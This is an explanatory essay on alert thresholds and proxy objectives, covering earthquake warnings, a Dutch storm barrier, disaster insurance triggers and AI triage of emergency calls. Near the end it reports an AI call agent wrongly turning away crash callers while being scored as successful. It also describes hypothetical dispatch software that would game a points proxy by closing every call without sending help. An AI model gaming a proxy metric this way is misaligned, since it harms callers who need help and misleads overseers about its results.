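The alert rules use magnitude (the size of the earthquake) and intensity (the strength of shaking at a given place, on a scale from I to XII). The State of California's *Earthquake Warning California* lists two sets of thresholds. MyShake, a phone app, sends alerts for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more to places where the forecast is for at least weak shaking (intensity III). Wireless Emergency Alerts, which reach phones without an app, require at least magnitude 5.0 and light shaking (intensity IV). *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) describes two levels that Google uses on Android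 phones outside the American system: a "BeAware" message for light shaking, and a "TakeAction" alert for stronger shaking, from about intensity V, which fills the screen and plays a loud sound.

Each of these thresholds implies a probability of damage once we know how far predictions tend to miss. Suppose, for illustration, that errors in predicted intensity follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and that slight damage begins at intensity VI. The probabilities of damage at the edge of each alert area would then be as follows.

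| Alert | Predicted intensity at the edge | Chance of damage there | How much worse a miss is than a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyShake | III | 0.1% | 740 times |
| Wireless Emergency Alert | IV | 2.3% | 43 times |
| Android TakeAction | V | 16% | 5 times |

The order makes some sense, because people who install an app have asked for alerts, while a siren on every phone in a city at 4 a.m. is disruptive. But the gap between 740 and 5 is very large for the same danger to the same person, and probably nobody chose it deliberately.

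An earthquake alert can reach people who don't need it because the threshold is low or because the magnitude estimate is too high. Both happened in June 2026, when more than a million people received alerts for a magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits, California, according to CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people*. Many felt little or nothing. People in Oakland and Berkeley received alerts because the minimum for delivery was weak shaking, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026). Only a higher threshold would have prevented those alerts. The alert also reached Reno, Nevada, more than 180 miles away, because the first magnitude estimate was too high, as Christie Rowe of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory told Palma (2026), in *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern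 Nevadans*. A better estimate would have kept the alert from reaching Reno.

Rowe said she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered, and many users seem to agree. Stogaitis reports that, of the people who answered Google's survey after an alert but had felt no earthquake, 79% still called the alert very helpful. This suggests that F, the future harm of a false alarm, is small for earthquakes. But the survey probably overstates users' approval, since people who found the alerts annoying had less reason to answer and those who had turned them off never saw the survey.

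Late alerts look like a bigger problem than needless ones. In *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025), 85% of the people who gave feedback had felt shaking, so roughly 15% had a needless alert. But only 36% received the alert before the shaking started, while 28% received it during the shaking and 23% afterwards.

### Turkey, February 2023

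At 04:17 on February 6, 2023, an earthquake of magnitude 7.8 struck south-east Turkey, and another large one followed later that day. Together they killed more than 55,000 people. Google's earthquake alert system was running on Android phones, which more than 70% of phone users in Turkey had. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google sent its strongest alert to 469 people, although ten million people within 98 miles of the epicentre could have received it, with up to 35 seconds of warning.

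The system had badly underestimated the earthquake. Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* reports that the system estimated a magnitude of 4.5 after 7.1 seconds and never went above 4.9. That highest estimate was 2.9 units too low. Because magnitude is logarithmic, the real earthquake released about 22,000 times as much energy as the estimate implied. About half a million phones within 64 kilometres got the BeAware message, which doesn't override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting and would have woken few people.

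We can roughly separate the effect of the alert threshold from that of the faulty estimate by changing only the threshold. If Google had also used the loud alert for light shaking, with the same faulty estimate, the loud alert would have reached the half million people who got the weaker message. No choice between the two alert levels could have helped the other roughly nine and a half million. In the second earthquake, which the system estimated at magnitude 6.1 to 6.3 instead of 7.5, 8,158 phones got the strong alert and almost four million got the weak one. The same threshold change would have made a large difference in that earthquake, but it would also have woken more people for minor earthquakes on other nights.

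Google later revised the algorithm to follow an earthquake for 30 seconds instead of ten and to be more selective about phones that give noisy readings. The weaker alert no longer makes phones vibrate, because the vibration disturbed the sensors measuring the earthquake. When Google's researchers ran the first earthquake through the new version, it produced ten million strong alerts and 67 million weak ones. The estimate began at magnitude 4.6 after 6.3 seconds and reached 7.4 after 24 seconds.

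This re-run is encouraging, but Google tested the repair on the same earthquake that had exposed the fault. The repair also doesn't remove the conflict between speed and accuracy. By 24 seconds the damaging waves would have travelled 70 to 85 kilometres, so the people nearest the epicentre could benefit only from alerts based on lower, earlier estimates.

New earthquakes are a better test. When two earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck Venezuela in June 2026, the system sent 11.4 million alerts, including 1.4 million of the strongest kind. Simon's article suggests that the alerts saved perhaps several hundred people, while more than 2,000 died. The system did much more than it had in Turkey. But Mousavi helped to create the system, and the article doesn't estimate how many people should have had the strongest alert, so nobody can calculate the share of them it missed, which was the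 number that mattered in Turkey. Google told the BBC in 2023 that the system had "performed well" in the Turkish earthquakes, but the full figures came out more than two years after the earthquakes.

### An earthquake that never happened

On December 4, 2025, phones in California and Nevada received an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The alert came from ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's warning system for the west coast. Robert de Groot, ShakeAlert's operations lead, told KQED that it was the first completely false alert the system had delivered.

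USGS published a preliminary explanation in January, *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). Software at the processing centre had misread data from five stations. Three gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres. The seismometer at a fourth malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a town, picked up local noise. The system had safeguards against such signals, but they failed to stop the alert.

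A rule that requires several stations to agree protects against false alarms only if the stations fail independently. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false reading in a given period, three independent stations would all be wrong once in a billion periods on average. If they share a communications link that fails once in 1,000 periods, all three can be wrong that often. Designers who overlook the shared link may think the rule is much stricter than it is.

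Raising the magnitude threshold enough to block this alert would have meant setting it above 5.9, which would have left people without warning of many real and damaging earthquakes. Requiring agreement from more distant stations would address the malfunction more directly, but the system would have to wait for the wave to reach them. If the P-wave travels six kilometres a second and the next station is 20 kilometres further away, the alert comes more than three seconds later. The agency is changing how its software recognises false triggers and intends to keep detection extremely fast. It can do both only if the software can tell a broken link from a real wave without waiting for more data.

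### How the Maeslant barrier closes

There are hours, rather than seconds, to decide whether to close the Maeslant barrier in the Netherlands. Its two enormous floating doors can shut the Nieuwe Waterweg, the channel between Rotterdam and the North Sea. A computer called BOS, from the Dutch for "decision and support system", predicts water levels and directs the closure. The rule is to close the barrier when the predicted water level is more than 3.00 metres above the Dutch reference level at Rotterdam, or more than 2.90 metres above it at Dordrecht, further inland.

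The barrier opened in 1997. Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman, in *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*, note that for the next 26 years it closed only in tests or when its operators intervened. The first automatic closure came on December 21, 2023, during Storm Pia. Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues (2024), in *Stormvloedrapport SR101*, the Dutch water authority's report on the storm, give the timetable:

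| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 01:00 | BOS pages the operating team |
| 12:10 | The port gets a first warning |
| 16:30 | The port gets the request to stop shipping, with two hours to comply |
| 18:30 | The signals at the barrier turn red |
| 20:10 | The doors float out into the channel |
| 21:30 | Both doors rest on the bottom |
| About 02:00 | The river side is now higher than the sea side |
| About 04:30 | The doors are back in their docks |
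| About 05:00 | Ships can pass again |

The timetable fits the cost-loss rule well, because each step costs more than the one before. Paging a few engineers 19 hours ahead is cheap enough to do when a storm surge is only possible, while stopping ships is expensive and can wait until the forecast is more certain. Designers who use one threshold for every step have to choose between preparing too late and disrupting people too often.

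Closing the barrier blocked the channel for about ten and a half hours. During a closure, ships can still reach the seaward terminals from the sea, but the older harbours behind the barrier are cut off, and a second barrier closes the parallel Hartel canal. If a closure cost shipping €5 million and prevented €1 billion of flood damage (both invented figures), a 0.5% chance of that flood would justify closing. The dikes around Rotterdam are higher than 3.00 metres, so a forecast of that level is far from certain disaster. The fixed level therefore includes a large allowance for error, as an earthquake alert for light shaking does.

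It also makes close decisions unavoidable. The national forecast issued at 10:00 that morning predicted a water level of exactly 3.00 metres at Rotterdam if the barrier stayed open. Forecasts for the main coastal stations in this storm ranged from 3 centimetres too low to 58 centimetres too high. BOS makes its own calculation, and that evening it closed the doors at the time it had first planned. But a slightly lower forecast could have left the barrier open, and nobody can check how high the water at Rotterdam would then have risen, because the closed barrier held it to 2.44 metres.

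The operating team watched BOS, ready to step in if it broke down or seemed about to make a wrong decision, but neither happened. Dutch engineers had given the decision to software partly because they expected people to make too many mistakes in a rare and stressful event. This made a correct specification very important, so the developers used formal methods, which describe a system in mathematical language that other programs can check. Jan Tretmans, Klaas Wijbrans and Michel Chaudron described the work in 2001. The developers modelled the communication between BOS and the systems around it in a language called Promela. A program called SPIN then searched the model's possible sequences of events for errors, such as two systems each waiting for the other. The developers wrote much of the remaining specification in Z, a notation based on set theory, and checked it by machine for inconsistencies.

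Such checks can find a sequence of messages that a tester might never think to try and that would leave the doors stuck halfway. They can't establish that 3.00 metres is the right level or that the forecast will be accurate, so a formally verified program can still close the doors at the wrong time.

The barrier's reliability affects Rotterdam's safety much more than it affects the decision of when to close. The original requirement was no more than one failure in 1,000 closures. A reassessment in the 2000s put the rate nearer one in ten, and after improvements the authority worked with about one in 100. Even a barrier that fails one time in ten prevents 90% of the expected loss, so the threshold for closing rises by only about a ninth. But if a storm requires closure once in ten years, the barrier would fail when needed about once in 100 years at the worst estimate, once in 1,000 years at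 the later one, and once in 10,000 years at the original standard.

The barrier's closure during Storm Pia does little to show which estimate is right. A barrier that fails one time in ten would have had a 90% chance of closing that night, and one that met the original standard would have had a 99.9% chance. Test closures add some evidence, but not under storm conditions, so the estimates have to come mostly from analysing the barrier's parts.

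### Malawi's drought insurance

Automatic payouts use thresholds to avoid delay after a disaster. A conventional insurer sends people to measure the damage, which can take months. An index-based policy pays when a measurement such as rainfall passes an agreed value, so money can arrive quickly and with fewer disputes. The index is a proxy for the harm, and the mismatch between them is called basis risk.

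Malawi bought such a policy for the 2015–16 growing season from African Risk Capacity, an insurer linked to the African Union. Malawi paid about $5 million for up to $30 million in cover, according to ActionAid's *The wrong model for resilience*. The insurer's model, Africa RiskView, used satellite measurements of rainfall to estimate how many people a drought would affect, and the policy would pay out if that number was high enough.

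After poor rains, Malawi's government declared a national emergency in April 2016. The model estimated that 20,000 people would be short of food, while the country's assessment committee put the number at 6.5 million, according to The Nation's *Malawi to receive K6bn drought insurance payout*. The model's estimate was 0.3% of the committee's, and the policy paid nothing.

African Risk Capacity (2016) compared the satellite rainfall data with Malawi's rain gauges and found that they agreed. It then surveyed households and found that farmers had switched to maize that ripens in 90 days, while the model was set for a variety that takes 120 to 140. Maize is most vulnerable to drought around flowering, which comes weeks earlier in a fast-growing variety. A dry spell at that time can ruin the short-season crop when a slower one would still have time to recover. Once the crop was corrected, the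 model represented the drought reasonably well. The insurer amended the policy, and on November 14, 2016, about seven months after the emergency declaration, it announced a payout of roughly $8.1 million, or about $1.25 for each person in need.

The error arose in estimating hunger from rainfall, and changing the payout threshold could not sensibly have fixed it. A trigger low enough to pay out on an estimate of 20,000 people would have paid out in almost any year, and the premium would have risen to match.

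African Risk Capacity concluded that its technical engine was "a robust modelling platform" and that countries must check their inputs more carefully. ActionAid blamed the model, the data and the process. The insurer is right that the program ran as designed, and the model had been adapted to Malawi in consultation with its government. But the policy defined drought by the model's output, so the outdated crop in the model made that definition outdated too. Malawi was paid only because the insurer agreed to amend a contract under which it owed nothing. A commercial insurer might have refused. Malawi had also bought automatic cover for its speed, which it lost while waiting for the insurer to agree.

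An analyst could have exposed the danger before the season with a simple test, changing one assumption at a time to see how far the result moved. Switching from 130-day to 90-day maize would have raised the model's estimate of the number of hungry people from small to very large. GFDRR (2017), a disaster-risk fund managed by the World Bank, ran such tests on the model, including its estimates for maize in Malawi. The work began in November 2016, the month of the revised payout, and GFDRR called its results preliminary.

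Malawi kept using the insurance. After another drought, it received $11.2 million in August 2024, again months after it had declared a disaster, as AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million* (2024) reports. African Risk Capacity is now piloting a product in Malawi and Zambia that is meant to pay earlier, as Tufts University's *Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity* describes. Earlier money can do more good because families can buy food before they sell their animals. But a trigger that acts before the harvest relies on less complete information, so it will produce more false alarms and more misses, as an earthquake alert does when it goes out after six seconds instead of 24.

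### Jamaica's catastrophe bond

Jamaica's hurricane cover failed to pay after one storm for a different reason. In 2024 the World Bank issued a $150 million catastrophe bond for the country. Investors put up the money and earn interest, but Jamaica keeps some or all of the investors' money if a hurricane meets the bond's conditions. Those conditions depend on the storm's path and the air pressure at its centre, since lower pressure generally means stronger winds.

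Hurricane Beryl passed just south of the island in July 2024 as a Category 4 storm. It tore roofs off houses and ruined crops in the southern parishes, but its pressure in the zones the contract covered stayed above the level required for a payout, so the bond paid nothing. On October 28, 2025, Hurricane Melissa came ashore as a Category 5 storm with a central pressure of about 892 millibars, among the lowest ever recorded at landfall in the Atlantic. The bond paid the full $150 million within weeks.

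Jamaica's bond did not pay after Beryl because the country had bought protection against only the rarest and worst hurricanes. Many people saw this as a failure, but unlike in Malawi, nobody had misread the event. Jamaica's other insurance, from the Caribbean's shared risk pool, did pay. A looser trigger on the bond would have cost more. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a strict trigger is met in 2% of years and a looser one in 6%. The average annual payout on $150 million would rise from $3 million to $9 million, and investors charge more than the average payout. For the same premium, Jamaica could insure only about a third as much under the looser trigger, so it would have received roughly $50 million from the bond after Melissa instead of $150 million.

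That can be a sensible choice for a government that can pay for moderate storms from its budget and other policies. It is harder to defend to a farmer whose house lost its roof in Beryl, because the threshold is based on the state's finances and ignores hers. Even the full payout was small beside the damage from Melissa, which the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank estimated at $8.8 billion. Melissa is also a weak test of how closely the index follows harm, since almost any hurricane index would have paid for a storm that strong. Storms like Beryl, which do serious damage but fall just short of the threshold, are a better test.

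## What is AI on emergency calls asked to achieve?

Software can analyse an emergency call while the caller is still talking and show the dispatcher a prompt once a calculated probability passes a trigger threshold. The cost-loss rule applies to this threshold as it does to a flood barrier's, but somebody must first choose which probability to calculate, such as the chance that the patient's heart has stopped or the chance that the patient can safely wait.

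### From a voice to a prompt

Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested the best-documented system of this kind, which uses technology from the Danish company Corti. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes its two stages. A speech-recognition model turns the audio into text, and a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, uses the text to predict whether the call concerns a cardiac arrest. The classifier recalculates the probability every second from everything said so far, and an alert appears if the result passes the threshold. The dispatcher gets no explanation of the alert. *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services* points out that the details of the model are proprietary, so outside researchers can't easily work out an explanation either.

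This design could be used for more than detecting cardiac arrest. Developers train the classifier on past calls, and their labels determine what it detects. If they label the calls in which the patient's heart had stopped, it learns to identify the sickest patients. If they instead label the calls in which the patient did well without an ambulance, the same two stages identify patients who can wait. A service with a single severity score from 0 to 100 could serve either purpose without retraining the classifier. Scores above 80 could prompt the dispatcher to send help at once, and scores below 20 could prompt them to send nobody yet.

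### Cardiac arrests in Copenhagen

A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can talk the caller through chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. Researchers in Copenhagen first compared software for detecting cardiac arrests with dispatchers on recorded calls. The software flagged 84.1% of the true cardiac arrests (its sensitivity) and did not flag 97.3% of the other calls (its specificity). Its sensitivity was higher than the dispatchers' and its specificity slightly lower.

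Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, then tested the same model on live calls in a randomised trial. Over 16 months it processed 169,049 calls, including 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests. Its accuracy barely changed from the recorded calls, which is a good sign, since models often do worse outside the data that their developers used. Scaled to 10,000 calls, the results were roughly these:

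| | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised, out of 66 | 51 | 56 |
| False alarms | 40 | 258 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 56% | 18% |

Cardiac arrests are so rare that the small difference between the software's specificity (97.4%) and the dispatchers' (99.6%) produces more than six times as many false alarms from the software.

Whenever the software flagged a call, the trial randomly showed the alert to the dispatcher or hid it. The main comparison included 654 flagged calls that were true cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of these arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, even though the alert appeared some 20 seconds before the average dispatcher recognised the arrest.

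This is weaker evidence against the software than it sounds. Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points. But the comparison covered only cardiac arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of those, so recognition could have risen by at most 9.5 points even if dispatchers had followed every alert. A rough confidence interval for the effect runs from two points worse to seven points better. The trial therefore can't rule out an improvement of five points, which would be well worth having.

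Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result to dispatchers not following the alerts, and suggest more training and fewer false alarms. The dispatchers had some reason for caution, because more than four in five alerts were wrong. If they had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or 28 for each extra arrest recognised. If recognition raised a patient's chance of survival by five percentage points (an invented figure), each life saved would take about 560 extra urgent responses. That may still be worthwhile, since the extra responses would have added only 2.7% to the city's urgent dispatches, but as with Hong Kong's second ambulances, it depends on who else needs those crews.

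The trial's main measure, the share of true cardiac arrests that dispatchers recognised, doesn't count false alarms. A service that chose its threshold only to maximise that share would set the threshold at zero and treat every call as a cardiac arrest.

### Ranking patients who are already waiting

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that gave the software a narrower job. When an ambulance becomes free and two or more low-priority patients are waiting, the dispatcher has to decide who gets it, and the tool marks the patient at highest risk. Somebody will get the ambulance in any case, so the tool can't raise a false alarm, but a wrong ranking still delays the patient who needed help more.

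The tool uses the answers and notes that nurses type during the call, not the audio. It predicts four outcomes and combines them into one score with these weights:

- 4 for abnormal findings when the crew first examines the patient;
- 2 for a journey to hospital with lights and sirens;
- 1 for treatment or certain other actions by the crew;
- 1 for admission to hospital within 72 hours or death within 30 days.

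If the tool adds the four probabilities directly, a ten-point rise in the chance of abnormal findings counts as much as a 40-point rise in the chance of admission or death. That is defensible if the aim is to find who needs a crew in the next half-hour, because a patient who dies three weeks later may not have needed one sooner. The second and third outcomes are more doubtful because they depend on the crew's habits as well as the patient's condition. *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model*, a paper by Singapore researchers, makes a similar objection to a London model that predicted whether patients would be taken to hospital, calling that outcome neither an accurate nor an objective sign of severity.

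Spangler and colleagues judged the dispatchers' choices by a different measure, the National Early Warning Score, which combines vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate. They counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, or to one tied for highest. Across 1,245 situations at two dispatch centres, dispatchers with the tool chose correctly 68.3% of the time, and dispatchers without it 62.5%. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time. With the tool, dispatchers therefore made about one more correct choice in every 17 situations, and their margin over chance nearly doubled.

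The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). Spangler and colleagues stopped the trial before reaching their planned 1,500 situations because the study had to be included in a doctoral thesis. They also warn that filling in missing vital signs with a different set of random numbers can make the result non-significant. The trial doesn't show whether any patient recovered better.

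The researchers' choice of measure deserves some credit, because a test on the tool's own four outcomes would have favoured the tool over dispatchers, who may have a different but reasonable idea of need. But the researchers had picked the weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1 to make the tool's score behave like the early warning score. Nobody had tuned the dispatchers' judgements in that way, so the comparison still slightly favoured the tool.

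Swedish dispatchers followed the software far more often than Copenhagen dispatchers seem to have. They sent the ambulance to the software's first choice in 81% of cases, compared with 54% when they couldn't see the ranking. One likely reason is that they pressed a button for the ranking just as they had to decide, while the Copenhagen alert interrupted dispatchers and was usually wrong.

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a scoping review from September 2026, found only one randomised trial among five studies of AI that supports dispatch decisions.

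### Seattle looks for callers who can wait

Seattle's fire department uses Corti's software for the opposite purpose. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the software analyses all of the city's 911 medical calls and prompts dispatchers to transfer some callers to a nurse line. The nurses work in Texas for American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor. They can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send the patient to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance.

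Corti's first work in Seattle, before the pandemic, had the same aim as its work in Copenhagen, and tested whether its software could detect signs of cardiac arrest in Seattle calls. The department then used the software to check completed calls, and it could review far more of them than staff had time for. Live prompts for the nurse line began in December 2023. Callers didn't know about them, and the department confirmed their use only in late May 2026, two months after The Seattle Times began asking.

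A wrong prompt here, if the dispatcher follows it, keeps an ambulance from somebody who needs one, which is called under-triage. Following a wrong alert in Copenhagen instead sends an ambulance to somebody who didn't need it. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 callers could safely wait, the other 8,000 need an ambulance, and software finds the first group as accurately as Corti's model found cardiac arrests in Copenhagen. It would produce 1,700 correct prompts and 208 wrong ones, so 89% of its prompts would be right, compared with 18% in Copenhagen. That percentage gives no extra weight to under-triage, which would result from each of the 208 wrong prompts if dispatchers followed them. Nobody has published the real accuracy of Seattle's prompts.

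The department's stated aim was consistency. Some dispatchers used the nurse line much more than others, and officials hoped that prompts would narrow the gap. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director, who co-authored the Copenhagen trial, said in 2025 that this hadn't happened.

A 2024 Corti press release quoted Sayre crediting the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. In May 2026 a department spokesperson corrected the figure to 32%, and Corti added that the increase was in line with the department's protocols.

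The average diversion rate can rise without dispatchers becoming more consistent. If one dispatcher had diverted 5% of calls and another 15%, and both increased their diversions by 32%, they would now divert 6.6% and 19.8%, and the gap between them would have grown from 10 to 13.2 percentage points.

The 32% is also hard to interpret. The nurse line was less than two years old when the prompts began, and 911 calls were increasing, so diversions might have risen anyway. Even if the prompts caused the whole increase, it is an improvement only if the additional callers could safely wait, and any who could not were under-triaged. The department told Beekman that it had no metrics to share on whether the AI was improving outcomes. Sayre nevertheless told the 2025 meeting that "we have now validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls. He is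 right if "work" means that prompts appear and dispatchers divert more callers, but increasing diversions was never the stated aim.

### Ambulances without a time limit

A contract that the city changed in 2022, before the live prompts, affects what happens after a diversion. AMR's ambulances generally had to arrive within set times or the company faced penalties. When the nurse line opened, the department exempted ambulances ordered by nurses on the line from the time standards and the tracking. Beekman reports in *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight* that most callers on the nurse line still travel to hospital by ambulance. Lisa Herbold, who chaired the council's public safety committee when the line opened, said she hadn't known that most did, or that the city would stop tracking those rides.

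As at Tarnside, excluding slow journeys can improve the reported figures. Suppose a contractor gets 1,000 requests a month and reaches 850 on time, or 85%. Dispatchers then start transferring the 200 least urgent callers to nurses. Since low-priority patients tend to wait longest, suppose 60 of these 200 would have had a late ambulance. The contractor now reports on 800 requests, of which 710 are on time, or 89%. The nurses order ambulances for 120 of the transferred callers, but the figure excludes those journeys, however long the patients wait.

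If prompts raise the number of diversions by 32%, to 264, and the additional callers are similar to those already diverted, the reported figure rises again, to 90%. The number of untimed ambulance journeys rises from 120 to 158.

The exemption also gives the contractor a financial reason to make the exempt patient wait when two patients need the only free ambulance, because it pays a penalty only if the other patient is delayed. That order may often be medically right, since the nurse line is for minor problems. But the incentive stays the same if the exempt patient gets worse, or if the dispatcher was wrong to transfer the call.

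Some of the improvement in such figures would be real. The city and AMR say that diversion lets the system respond faster to true emergencies, and in the example 80 callers a month no longer use an ambulance. But the on-time figure doesn't show how much of the improvement is real and how much comes from the exemption. Outsiders could search the response times produced under England's eight-minute target for signs of manipulation, but they can't do the same for ambulances that nurses order in Seattle, because the city doesn't collect those times.

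Other cities with nurse lines have avoided this by keeping response-time standards for ambulances that nurses recommend, or by automatically raising the priority of a patient whose ambulance is late. These constraints let a service divert callers without leaving any of them to wait indefinitely.

The best-known delay on Seattle's nurse line happened before the AI prompts existed. In 2022 Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 and was transferred to the line. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, although she called back several times, and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and AMR, alleging that she never received care. Both denied the allegations, partly because it is unclear when she died and whether the wait caused her death. AMR settled the case in the summer of 2026.

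The live prompts began in December 2023, so they can't have affected her call. *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident database, nevertheless says that the AI contributed to at least one wrongful-death lawsuit. Hogan's case is evidence about the nurse line and its exemption, which are still in force, and not about the software. However, software that sends more people to the line exposes more people to the same terms.

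### The department's defence

City officials and Corti both answer critics mainly by saying that dispatchers make every decision. Chris Lombard, an assistant fire chief, told Beekman that dispatchers who ignore a prompt face no penalty. A penalty would turn advice into something close to an order. In KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026), fire chief Harold Scoggins gave a fast-growing number of calls and a limited number of crews as the reason for using the tool.

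The two trials suggest that dispatchers are free to ignore the software, but that this freedom offers limited protection. Copenhagen's dispatchers kept to their own judgement, while Sweden's followed the software four times out of five. If the prompts caused Seattle's increase in diversions, dispatchers there follow at least some of them. To know which prompts to ignore, they would need to learn what happened to the callers they transferred, but the department doesn't track those calls.

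Scoggins told the council's public safety committee in September 2026 that the department doesn't track diverted calls because they concern minor emergencies and "they are now out of our system", according to Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. But the decision to transfer a call is the one that most needs checking. If the department stops following a call because it classified the call as minor, it can't discover that the classification was wrong.

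Bob Kettle, who chairs the committee, replied that residents want to know whether help will come and how soon. He wants the city to track these waits and to consider time limits. AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to any change. Scoggins said the department hadn't asked the company yet but could.

In 2019 one of the city's technology officers warned the fire department that using AI on medical calls could treat some groups worse. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that her memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race. She recommended safeguards, including a plan to inform the public, but her recommendations apparently had almost no effect, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026).

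A system that begins with speech recognition may mistranscribe callers with some accents. If the first stage turned "he's not breathing" into "he's now breathing", the second would receive false evidence that the patient was breathing. Such errors would be more common for callers whose speech was rare in the training data, so their calls might trigger more prompts for the nurse line. Scoggins says that Seattle's prompts also depend on pace and tone, which vary between languages and with some disabilities. These risks are a reason to test whether the system discriminates, though they don't prove that it does. The city has published no such test.

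Spangler and colleagues did a little more in the Swedish trial, finding that age and sex added nothing to their predictions of a patient's vital signs once they knew the patient's risk score. But the trial accepted only people with a Swedish personal identity number, which excludes visitors and many recent immigrants.

*Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia, 2022), a public report for Seattle's City Auditor, examines the older dispatch software that recommends which fire and ambulance units to send. The city has not assessed Corti's prompts under its surveillance ordinance.

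Officials told the council in September that the University of Washington was studying the prompts' effectiveness, but gave few details. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a machine-generated summary of November's coverage, says that UW Medicine, the university's health system, has shared no results or timetable. It also says that the mayor's office has promised a public update on the city's uses of AI in early 2027. Some experts want the department to suspend the prompts until it has completed a public evaluation.

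The researchers may have better data than the city's answers suggest. The UW Department of Emergency Medicine's *Data system gives EMS leaders real-time insight into 911 response* (2026) describes a new link between Seattle's dispatch data and patient care records. Researchers could use it to see what paramedics found when they reached a caller. How useful it is for studying diversions depends on whether it includes patients who travelled in an ambulance ordered by a nurse, or who never got an ambulance. Sayre is a professor at the university, so it also matters who carries out the study and what they count as success.

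### Two narrower uses

New Orleans gives AI more independence than Seattle does, but for a much smaller task. City officials confirmed on August 6, 2026 that an automated voice agent had answered one category of 911 calls since 2023 without callers being told, according to ComplianceHub.wiki (2026). These calls are repeat reports of a crash that the centre already knows about, from callers within 200 metres of it. The agent is meant to keep duplicate reports from occupying call-takers, because a serious crash on a busy road can produce dozens of calls, and a person with a different emergency has to wait while call-takers answer them.

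The 200-metre limit keeps the number of possible mistakes low. A circle of that radius covers about an eighth of a square kilometre. In a city of 400 square kilometres with 1,000 emergency calls a day, spread evenly, an unrelated call would come from inside the circle in the hour after about one crash in 76, and more often in a crowded district. The harder case is a second crash close to the first, perhaps when a driver runs into the stopped traffic. People reporting the second crash would be in the same place and describe the same kind of event, so the system could easily treat their reports as duplicates. If the centre counted only the calls kept away from call-takers, it would record that mistake as a success, so it would also have to check how many of those calls contained new information.

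Craighead County, Arkansas, uses an AI agent for non-emergency calls. The agent is meant to handle routine requests so that dispatchers are free for emergencies, and a call counts as a success if it ends without needing a dispatcher. The agent wrongly told some people reporting crashes to file their reports online. By that measure, those calls also succeeded, because the callers got an answer without speaking to a dispatcher.

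The two limits give different amounts of protection. In New Orleans, the centre knows about the crash before the agent answers, so losing one more report of it usually does little harm. In Craighead County, the only initial sign that a call is minor is the number the caller dialled. People in a crash may choose the non-emergency line because nobody seems badly hurt, but still need an officer at the scene. If they give up on the agent and dial 911, their first call can still appear in the statistics as resolved by the agent.

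## Why do objectives that work on ordinary days fail in a crisis?

On an ordinary day, most of the calls that Craighead County's agent ends without a dispatcher are probably routine, so their number is a reasonable measure of success. That number could become misleading if an ice storm filled the non-emergency line with calls about crashes that need an officer. It could also become misleading if a developer trained the agent to end as many calls as possible, because the agent might learn to end calls that it should pass on.

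People choose a proxy because it tracks what they care about in the situations they know. Most proxies can stop tracking it when a crisis, or software that optimizes the proxy very hard, produces unfamiliar situations.

### A proxy that stops tracking its goal

Suppose a dispatch centre earns two points for a call closed within ten minutes, one point for a call closed later but within an hour, and nothing after that. In an ordinary week, 49% of calls take more than an hour, and help comes too late to do any good. Another 50% close within the hour, after a crew has helped. The last 1% close within ten minutes because someone closed them by mistake and no crew went. If the real values of these outcomes are 0, 1 and −5, respectively, the correlation between points and real value is 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1, so more points usually go with better outcomes.

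During a storm, overloaded staff close 20% of calls without sending anyone, and the other two groups shrink to 40% each. The average score rises from 0.52 points to 0.80, but the average real value falls from 0.45 to −0.60, and the correlation between them becomes −0.67. Software trained to maximise points would close every call immediately, even without a storm, because that earns 2 points per call, although the real value per call is −5.

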